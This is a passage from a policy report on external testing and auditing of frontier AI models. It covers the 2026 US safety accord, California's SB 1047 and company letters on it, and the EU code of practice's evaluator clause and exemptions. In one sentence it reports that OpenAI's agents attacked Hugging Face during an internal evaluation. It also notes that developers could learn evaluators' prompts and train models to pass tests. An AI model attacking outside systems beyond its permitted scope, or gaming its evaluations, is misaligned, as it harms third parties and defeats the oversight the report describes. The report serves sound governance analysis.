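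The findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them, so it requires less disclosure than the Illinois law does.

The accord created no new legal requirements but left room for later legislation, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally" binding and expected the industry to police itself, while the House speaker, Mike Johnson, called it voluntary, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. By signing, the leaders of Meta and xAI stated that they consider outside audits critical to a safe future, but they did not commit either company to support a law requiring such audits.

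### Whether voluntary testing makes a mandate unnecessary

One argument for leaving testing voluntary is speed. CAISI and a developer can revise an agreement as soon as a new kind of model appears, whereas a legislature may need years to amend a statute. NIST says it made the 2026 agreements flexible for this reason. The institutes had also completed dozens of evaluations before the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act.

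Trust may also make voluntary tests more revealing. A model is most dangerous without safeguards, and a developer may be more willing to share it in that state with a scientific partner than with a regulator that could use the results to fine the developer. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber operations, which few private auditors could match.

The classified expertise is a good reason to have the government do the testing, but Congress could require developers to submit to testing by the same experts in the same facilities. The argument from trust is harder to answer, because a company might volunteer less if testing were compulsory. A law could specify what access developers must give, as the EU's July regulation does, but it could not easily make engineers point out weaknesses the testers had missed.

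Meta and Nvidia have argued more broadly against compulsion, citing companies' incentives. In September Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. He said companies would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm, and gave Meta's delay of its Muse model for safety testing as an example. He also encouraged other laboratories to invite outside experts to review their work. Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem and that this reduces the need for new regulation, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

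These incentives are real but weakest for the harms that testing is meant to prevent. A company that loses customers over an unreliable chatbot can fix the chatbot. A lawsuit over a biological attack that killed thousands of people would come too late to prevent the deaths, and the damages could exceed what the company could pay.

The usual objection to voluntary testing is that one developer can defeat it by opting out, since the public is still exposed to whatever that developer releases. The developer with the most worrying model, or the one furthest behind its rivals, also has the most reason to skip a test that might delay its launch. In June 2026 Meta had not signed an agreement, and the government could press it to sign but could not require it to.

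How much a withdrawal matters depends on the purpose of the tests. If the government mainly wants to know what frontier models can do so that it can prepare its own defences, it can learn most of what it needs by testing models from five of the six developers. But even full participation isn't enough to keep a dangerous model off the market, because a developer can take part and then release the model anyway.

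The government can also pull back from the agreements. CAISI's current director took over after his predecessor, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of its models but kept its testing agreement, which suggests the agreements can survive a serious political dispute. But a future administration could close CAISI or change what it tests for, and developers would have no legal right to testing and no duty to seek it elsewhere.

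Amodei draws on Anthropic's own experience to defend voluntary action. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and its rivals follow to compete for staff and customers. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access as employees, and Amodei regards the accord as support for similar steps across the industry. But he doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and he wants legislation to require testing and auditing. He had already argued that Trump's June order should go further and make tests mandatory for cyber, biological and other severe risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

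## The letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Anthropic discussed the audit requirement in detail. OpenAI opposed the bill without mentioning the requirement, and press coverage of the letters from Meta and Google focused on other complaints.

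### What the bill required at each stage

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. The most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the duties would have applied to the next generation of models.

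Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to take reasonable care over safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but left the initial judgement to the developer. A senior officer had to sign a statement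 of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of release and every year afterwards. The developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The yearly audits would have started on 1 January 2026. The auditor would have received unredacted materials and reported on the developer's compliance, any violations and its internal controls. The public would have seen a redacted report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. California's Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for the audits, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Those rules were not due until January 2027, so the first year's auditors would have relied mainly on the profession's best practices.

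The audit in SB 1047 was a compliance audit, and the auditor did not have to run the model. But the auditor had to check compliance with the statute itself, including the duty of reasonable care, as well as with the developer's own protocol. An auditor who took that seriously would have had to decide whether the developer's tests were good enough, which is close to judging the model.

SB 1047 did not require a government test or official approval before a model's release. The committee wrote in its analysis that the bill created no state licensing regime. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, made the same point in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. An earlier draft, which the committee considered in June, would have required developers to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing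 a covered model, starting in 2028. The final text started the audits two years sooner but no longer made them a condition of release.

The largest fines applied only after a violation had caused harm or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that is $20 million and then $60 million. Before any harm occurred, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against any violation, and did not need an auditor's finding to do so. A judge could then presumably have blocked the release of an unreasonably risky model.

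### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed.

Anthropic wanted to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not "prescribe or enforce what is in it". The state could still act before harm occurred if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey argued that developers should have a duty to investigate such misuse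 and take reasonable steps to prevent it because, unlike a laptop manufacturer, they can train their product to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack.

In its letter, Anthropic argued against stricter rules, saying that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, and using it for the first time in a product launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic added that state agencies might be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes.

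Anthropic did not ask the legislature to remove or weaken the duty to hire an auditor, but three of its requests affected outside scrutiny. It wanted to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office whose jobs would have included accrediting auditors. It asked for lower expectations about precise, independently reproducible tests, which would have made a developer's results harder for outsiders to check. And it wanted to fix a possible "catch-22" in wording that could have prevented external testing of a model until the model had been tested. The final text exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, which seems to solve that problem.

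The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. Wiener said the legislature had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Comparing the earlier drafts with the final text shows which requests succeeded.

| Subject | Before the August amendments | Anthropic's request | Final text | Result |
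|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before harm | Large penalties possible without harm, on Anthropic's reading | Limit it to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Largest fines need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions possible for any violation | Partly granted |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Let companies choose the protocol's contents; weigh its quality after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care"; quality is relevant in court, but the law still lists required contents | Partly granted |
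| State oversight | Frontier Model Division accredits auditors and issues guidance | Abolish the division | Division abolished; agency and board set audit rules and guidance | Partly granted |
| Test procedures | Protocol identifies specific tests | Expect less precision and reproducibility | Protocol identifies a procedure; records must let third parties replicate it | Partly granted |
| Prices for models and computing | Uniform public price schedules | Delete | Deleted | Granted |
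| Cloud customers | Providers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Delete | Kept | Refused |
| Incident reports | Due within 72 hours | Allow 15 days | Due within 72 hours | Refused |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, extending to contractors | Protect direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Contractors included; covers reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |

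Anthropic also failed to get a catch-all category of "other grave harms" removed. It did get the references to perjury removed, which had alarmed start-up founders. Not every match in the table proves that Anthropic caused the change. Wiener had already said at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). But Anthropic's influence was clear enough that Consumer Watchdog complained, in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, that the bill was weaker after the company's suggestions.

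Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He did not ask Newsom to sign it. He thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden, and he approved of requiring developers to adopt protocols and be honest about them.

This time Amodei did raise the audits, noting that developers would have to undergo them but would not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations. He worried that auditors could end up enforcing the state agency's optional guidance on protocols, because the agency would also issue binding rules for auditors, who would measure compliance with a broad duty of care. He didn't expect that outcome, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to cause concern. He wrote that the clause could produce clear standards and a working "audit ecosystem" if the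 state implemented it well, but that auditors might neglect the central safety questions if the state implemented it badly.

Elsewhere in the letter he listed third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. So Anthropic objected to the state's control over what auditors would check, but not to hiring them.

The proposals in the letters are still much weaker than what Amodei had asked the US Senate for a year earlier. In July 2023 he wanted mandatory tests for every new model and a ban on deploying those that failed. Under Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, a company could write a weak protocol, follow it and release its model, and the state could intervene only if the danger was imminent. Dempsey presented it as an advantage that developers who honestly doubted catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, at their own peril. But these developers' models most need an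 outside check, and other people would also bear the risk.

Amodei explained to Newsom that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. That is a coherent reason to wait, but in 2023 he had also said that the science of testing was immature and still asked for mandatory tests.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the day Amodei wrote to Newsom. In it, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier systems safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them.

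Kwon gave two main reasons. First, he wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would dilute this expertise if they competed for the same scarce specialists. Second, he argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state.

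Kwon didn't mention audits, ask for changes to the liability provisions, or propose a clause that would have won OpenAI's support. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for national security risks. But Wiener was right that the objection was about who should enforce the rules, and Kwon gave no reason to think the rules themselves were unworkable.

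The letter is weaker as evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Congress. Altman had told senators in 2023 that models should face independent audits and pass specified tests before deployment. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one funded AI education, but he didn't describe any of them as requiring developers to let outsiders test a model.

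### Meta, Google, Microsoft and the trade associations

Meta came closest to attacking the testing requirement itself. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

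Sherman was writing about developers' own tests, but his argument also applies to audits, because auditors need a standard too. It was stronger against the June draft, which required tests sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm when there was no settled view of what would suffice. The final bill reduced the problem by letting developers devise their own procedure and requiring reasonable care, but a developer would still have had to guess what a court would consider careful.

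He also argued, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), that the bill would hold developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent and so discourage them from keeping their technology open. This mattered more to Meta than to OpenAI or Anthropic because Llama was an open model. The shutdown requirement in the final text applied only to copies that the developer controlled, and the text excluded harms to which the developer's model had not materially contributed. But the developer still had to consider what others might do to the model after release, which is very hard to test exhaustively for an open model. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open source or cover start-ups.

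Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, The Markup reported. A Reuters article in ThePrint attributed a similar warning to Meta. Google's argument was about the bill's overall burden on business, so it doesn't show whether Google would have accepted an audit in a lighter bill.

Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. The Markup grouped the company with the bill's opponents but quoted nothing from the letter. Brad Smith had supported licensing for high-risk AI the previous September. Neither fact establishes Microsoft's view of the audit clause, which is unknown.

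Trade associations made the harshest attacks. A coalition told Assembly members in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. It wanted a national approach and noted that many of its members had signed the voluntary White House commitments. After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto it, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees" and to liability "regardless of culpability". Neither phrase describes the final text well, because the bill required reasonable care, and a developer that takes reasonable care is less culpable than one that doesn't.

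### Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk backed the bill in a post on X on 26 August 2024. He said that it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He compared regulating AI with regulating any other product that could endanger the public. He didn't discuss the audits, liability or open models.

The endorsement went against xAI's immediate interest in one respect, because the company was building the computing capacity for models large enough to fall under the bill. Grok 3, released the following February, exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold by CSIS's count. But Musk also had commercial and personal quarrels with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and his short post on X did not commit xAI to anything. The post shows that he was willing to accept a law that contained an outside audit, but not that he wanted the audit.

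### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August and the Senate a day later. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

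These were not the developers' main arguments. Amodei had praised the bill's focus on models that needed substantial resources, because it spared smaller companies. Newsom also rejected a view close to Kwon's, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that if Congress did not act, a California-only approach might well be warranted, as long as it was based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He did not object to third-party audits.

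Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The group's work informed SB 53, the disclosure law that California enacted in 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the previous year's attempt. This was harsher than what Amodei had told Newsom about the amended SB 1047.

### Whether opposing the bill meant opposing external testing

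OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI said it shared the bill's safety goals but wanted federal rules, and Meta said it supported the responsible development of the most capable models but found the bill unworkable. The trade coalition cited its members' voluntary commitments as evidence that they took safety seriously.

Wiener thought those commitments made the opposition harder to justify. He told KQED that the bill simply required labs to do the safety testing they had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". He argued in hearings that a legal duty was needed because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years, or what pressure they would face to make a profit. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the companies were really worried about liability, which he called "alien to tech".

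Wiener's argument holds for the tests that developers would run themselves but is weaker for the audit. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 had promised some testing by independent experts. They had not promised a yearly audit under binding state rules, with a report to the attorney general, so they could oppose that requirement without breaking their word.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave The Markup a practical reason for wanting more than promises. In 2022, he said, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the necessary approval. He said that SB 1047, had it been in force, would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. One former employee's account can't establish how common such lapses were, and he was thinking at least partly of the bill's whistleblower provisions.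 But a compliance audit could find a skipped approval step without anyone testing the model.

Opposition to SB 1047 is poor evidence that most of these developers oppose external testing in general. Anthropic did not ask the legislature to drop the audit, though it later raised concerns about how the state would run it, and it ended up mildly favourable to the bill. OpenAI said it objected to state regulation, which is consistent with its support for federal audits in 2026. The public record of Google's and Microsoft's views on the audit is too thin to support a conclusion. Meta is the exception, because the shortage of agreed benchmarks it cited would be as much of a problem under a federal law.

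OpenAI's position also depended on a federal law that did not exist. Amodei told Newsom the same week that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but that he feared Congress would not act in time. He expected serious potential for misuse within one to three years. Congress has still not passed such a law more than two years later.

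## External evaluation in the EU code of practice

The European Union, unlike the United States, has passed a law on frontier models, the AI Act, but it does not specify who must evaluate them. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 that addresses this in a clause on independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains the clause, and Meta refused to sign.

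### What a company gains by signing

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs said they had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to narrow the scope.

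A company can comply with the Act without signing the code if it uses other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Lawyers disagree about how much signing protects a company. *AI Act*, by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance and that the Commission had announced stricter controls for everyone else. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* is more cautious, and notes that the code's own objectives include the understanding that following it does not guarantee compliance. The cautious reading is safer because it comes from the code itself. Even so, signatories get a method that the European AI Board has endorsed, while other companies have to design their own and convince the AI Office that it works.

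Signing also had practical advantages. The AI Office said it would work closely with providers during the first year, particularly those that adhered to the code, according to EUbusiness. A signatory normally has to give the office a full report on a model's risks by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

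The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### How the evaluator clause works

The clause is Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter. It applies when a signatory carries out a full risk assessment, which it must do at least before putting a model on the EU market and again after certain major changes. Every such assessment covers four risks:

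- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the signatory tests the model itself and gets qualified outsiders to test it, unless an exemption applies. It might use biologists for one risk and security researchers for another. The requirement for outside testing does not cover models that the company only uses internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so outside tests shortly before release might have come too late to prevent the attack.

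The signatory chooses the evaluators. They must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to access. The chapter's examples of suitable expertise include a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method that the evaluator designed, or three years' work in the field. The signatory must explain its choice to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval.

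Evaluators should get "adequate" access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal activity, its raw outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company has to supply relevant information about training data and past test results, as well as enough computing power and engineering help. The chapter describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most risks and methods.

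The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the model to pass. The word "adequate" is the weak point, because the company is the first to judge how much access a test needs and may weigh the security risk of giving more. Outside evaluators of frontier models have often had to work with limited access, so disputes are likely to arise over this judgement.

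After testing, the signatory includes any available reports from the evaluators in its own report to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. It must also say whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release the model. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the signatory publishes a summary of its own assessment, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

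An evaluator cannot veto a release. The signatory promises not to proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable, but it sets and applies the criteria itself. The AI Office can use its powers under the Act if it disagrees.

A separate measure requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers whom the company did not hire can therefore test its models, although the company still chooses who gets access.

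### The two exemptions

A signatory can skip external evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This standard has three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the new model must have no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially worse.

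Suppose a developer has a model that has already gone through the full assessment, including outside tests. It now wants to release a cheaper, compact version and a new flagship. For cyber risk, the comparison might look like this (the scores are invented):

| | Reference model | Compact version | New flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 70% | 66% | 81% |
| Cyber ability | 40% | 38% | 57% |
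| New way to cause harm | | None foreseen | Can run an intrusion for days without human help |
| Outside cyber evaluation | Done | Not required | Required |

The compact version is exempt from external evaluation if its safeguards are as good as the reference model's. The flagship fails the comparison on both benchmarks and on the new scenario. It would probably need outside evaluators for manipulation too, even if its persuasion score had not changed, because the comparison for every risk includes general ability. Smaller or cheaper versions of existing models can therefore qualify for the exemption much more easily than a company's next big release.

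The rules for choosing a reference model leave a gap, because a model can qualify even if nobody outside the company has ever tested it. It can qualify if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, the company knows it well, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The text also appears to let a company use an exempted model as the reference for the next one. If five successive models each gained two points on a cyber benchmark and the company called each gain minor, the fifth would be ten points above the last model that outsiders had tested. The company would still have to show each time that the risk had not materially increased, and the AI Office would receive its reasoning. If a model later stops qualifying as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

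The other exemption applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must allow for the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the exemption to the AI Office. A company that held such a call and then gave its evaluators 20 business days would need about eight weeks. The requirement to search early matters because a developer in a hurry would be tempted to search half-heartedly.

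Experts from 19 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on outside evaluation in July 2026, so it would be hard to argue in general that no evaluators exist. But there may be none available for a particular risk, especially if a test needs rare expertise or several developers want the same people at once.

### How the clause changed between drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, was broader and vaguer. According to the news site The Decoder, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", with the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of testers. The wording was "such as by the AI Office", so a company might have satisfied it with private evaluators alone, though The Decoder took it to mean that the AI Office would test the models.

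A second draft followed in December. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, which the final version reduced to ten. The third draft dropped key performance indicators (measurable targets) and relied more on reporting.

Two sample safety frameworks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, suggest how the exemption changed. The version based on the third draft has sections on "safely derived models" and independent external assessors. In its update for the final code, METR (2025) replaced the first with "similarly safe or safer models". A derived model is presumably one built from a model that has already been assessed. The final text allows comparison with an unrelated model, even another company's, if the signatory has enough information about it. If METR's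 headings follow the drafts closely, the exemption became wider.

The final clause no longer mentions the AI Office as a possible tester, lets the company choose its evaluators, and sets out the exemptions, all of which suited developers. But it also contains terms they had reason to resist, including access to models with few safeguards and the restriction on recording evaluators' work.

Developers could press for changes in the working groups open to all participants and, after the third draft, in separate workshops that the European Commission offered to model providers. The chairs acknowledged that the final chapter incorporated feedback from providers and involved "difficult trade-offs", but they did not attribute any wording to a particular company. The companies may well have influenced the evaluator clause, but nothing in the drafts connects a change in it to a request from Google,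 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or a trade association.

### Who signed, and what their signatures show

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Excerpts from the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering add Microsoft and show that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to UGGC Avocats, OpenAI had hinted soon after the code was published that it would sign.

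xAI has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. On external testing, though, it took on the same commitments as the four companies that signed everything.

The signatures are good evidence that these five companies would accept the evaluator clause, but much weaker evidence that any of them liked it. A company could leave out a whole chapter, as xAI did, but could not sign the safety chapter without Appendix 3.5. The Act would also have applied to companies that refused to sign, so they were choosing between two ways of complying with an existing law, which is different from asking a legislature to pass one.

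Even so, the clause goes further in one respect than SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed and Google criticised. The code requires outsiders to test the model itself, normally before release, and not just to audit the developer's compliance. The companies accepted the code, which suggests that outside testing alone was not why they objected to SB 1047.

In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to expect less precision and reproducibility from safety tests. A year later it signed a chapter of the EU code that lists reproducibility among the requirements for a rigorous evaluation. Anthropic may have changed its mind, testing methods may have improved, or the company may have found the requirement easier to accept in a voluntary code.

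OpenAI decided to sign the code about two months after Altman told the Senate that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous". The two positions are compatible because the code requires a company to notify the AI Office about its risk assessment, but not to wait for permission to release the model. Microsoft's signature is therefore not renewed support for the regulator's "gate" that Brad Smith described in 2023.

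### Enforcement since August 2026

When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it expected companies to have signed the code or to comply with the code's chapters in another way, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. If the office holds to that view, it will judge companies that did not sign, including Meta, against much the same standard for outside evaluation.

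One set of requests dealt with safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report on Boursorama, counted more than 30 requests on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity and named Anthropic and OpenAI among the recipients. These counts do not show that the Commission asked 30 companies about external testing.

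The Commission has not published a full list of the companies it asked about testing, or their answers. Virkkunen said in the summer that the requests did not cover every provider, because her staff had already been in close contact with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In November she said the recipients were all the main AI companies and that every one had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

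On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. Hardwareluxx reported that, as of October, the Commission had not found any company in breach of the Act.

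Separately, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested two American models. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the launch on 3 September. It also got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that month, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos and three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to share it, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. AFP reported that the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad.

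These tests, which Clubic presented as an early use of the AI Act, do not show that either company met the code's requirement for evaluators to examine a model before it goes on the market. In Anthropic's case, ENISA got access after months of negotiation, and the Commission did not say whether political pressure had produced the agreement. A European public body can wait months for a model when access depends on the developer's cooperation and Washington's export policy.

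By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all included some external testing for dangerous capabilities in their pre-release assessments. This does not establish that the evaluators had the time and access the code requires, or that they covered all four risks. It is also not publicly known whether any signatory has relied on an exemption. A company has to justify an exemption in its report to the AI Office, but the public sees only a summary of that report. The office can therefore check whether companies are using the exemptions as intended, but outside researchers mostly cannot.

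The AI Office is also trying to settle who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. It proposed a scoring system at its July workshop and published a report in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. Strict criteria could disqualify firms that depend on a few developers for most of their income, and a smaller pool of evaluators would make it easier for a company to say it could not find one.

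A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade them, whether they should see unreleased models and how long a company could delay their findings. Such evaluators could catch problems during internal testing, which the current clause leaves largely to the company. The workshop will not change signatories' obligations by itself. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in the summer of 2027.

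## Meta's opposition to binding tests in the United States and Europe

Meta is the only one of the six developers that signed no part of the EU code of practice. A year after it refused to sign, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against fixed government reviews of models in the United States. But he has also praised outside evaluators, and in September 2026 he signed the White House accord, which commits Meta to an outside assessment of its safety controls. Meta accepts external testing that it arranges itself but has resisted rules that would require such testing, for different reasons in the EU and the United States.

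### Kaplan's two objections to the EU code

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final text. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. According to LatestLY, he also sided with more than 40 large European businesses that had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on implementation.

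None of the passages that the press quoted mentions outside evaluators, and the code also has chapters on transparency and copyright. But Meta could have signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did, so copyright alone does not explain its refusal to sign.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty is an objection to this particular code. Some of its terms are vague, such as the evaluator clause's requirement of "adequate" access. But a company that doesn't sign has hardly more certainty, because it has to guess what the AI Office will accept in place of the whole clause. Brad Smith of Microsoft said his company would probably sign the same code and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

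Kaplan's second complaint, that the code goes beyond the Act, is stronger, and it may well be correct about the evaluator clause. If CSIS is right that in-house evaluation satisfies Article 55, the code adds a duty that the legislators left out, though Virkkunen reads the Act differently. The complaint would not apply to a statute that explicitly required outside testing. Meta had opposed a bill of roughly that kind, California's SB 1047, for other reasons.

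### What the refusal changes legally

Meta must still comply with the AI Act after refusing to sign the code, and it has to show compliance without the code's ready-made method. EU officials said companies that did not sign might face greater scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025).

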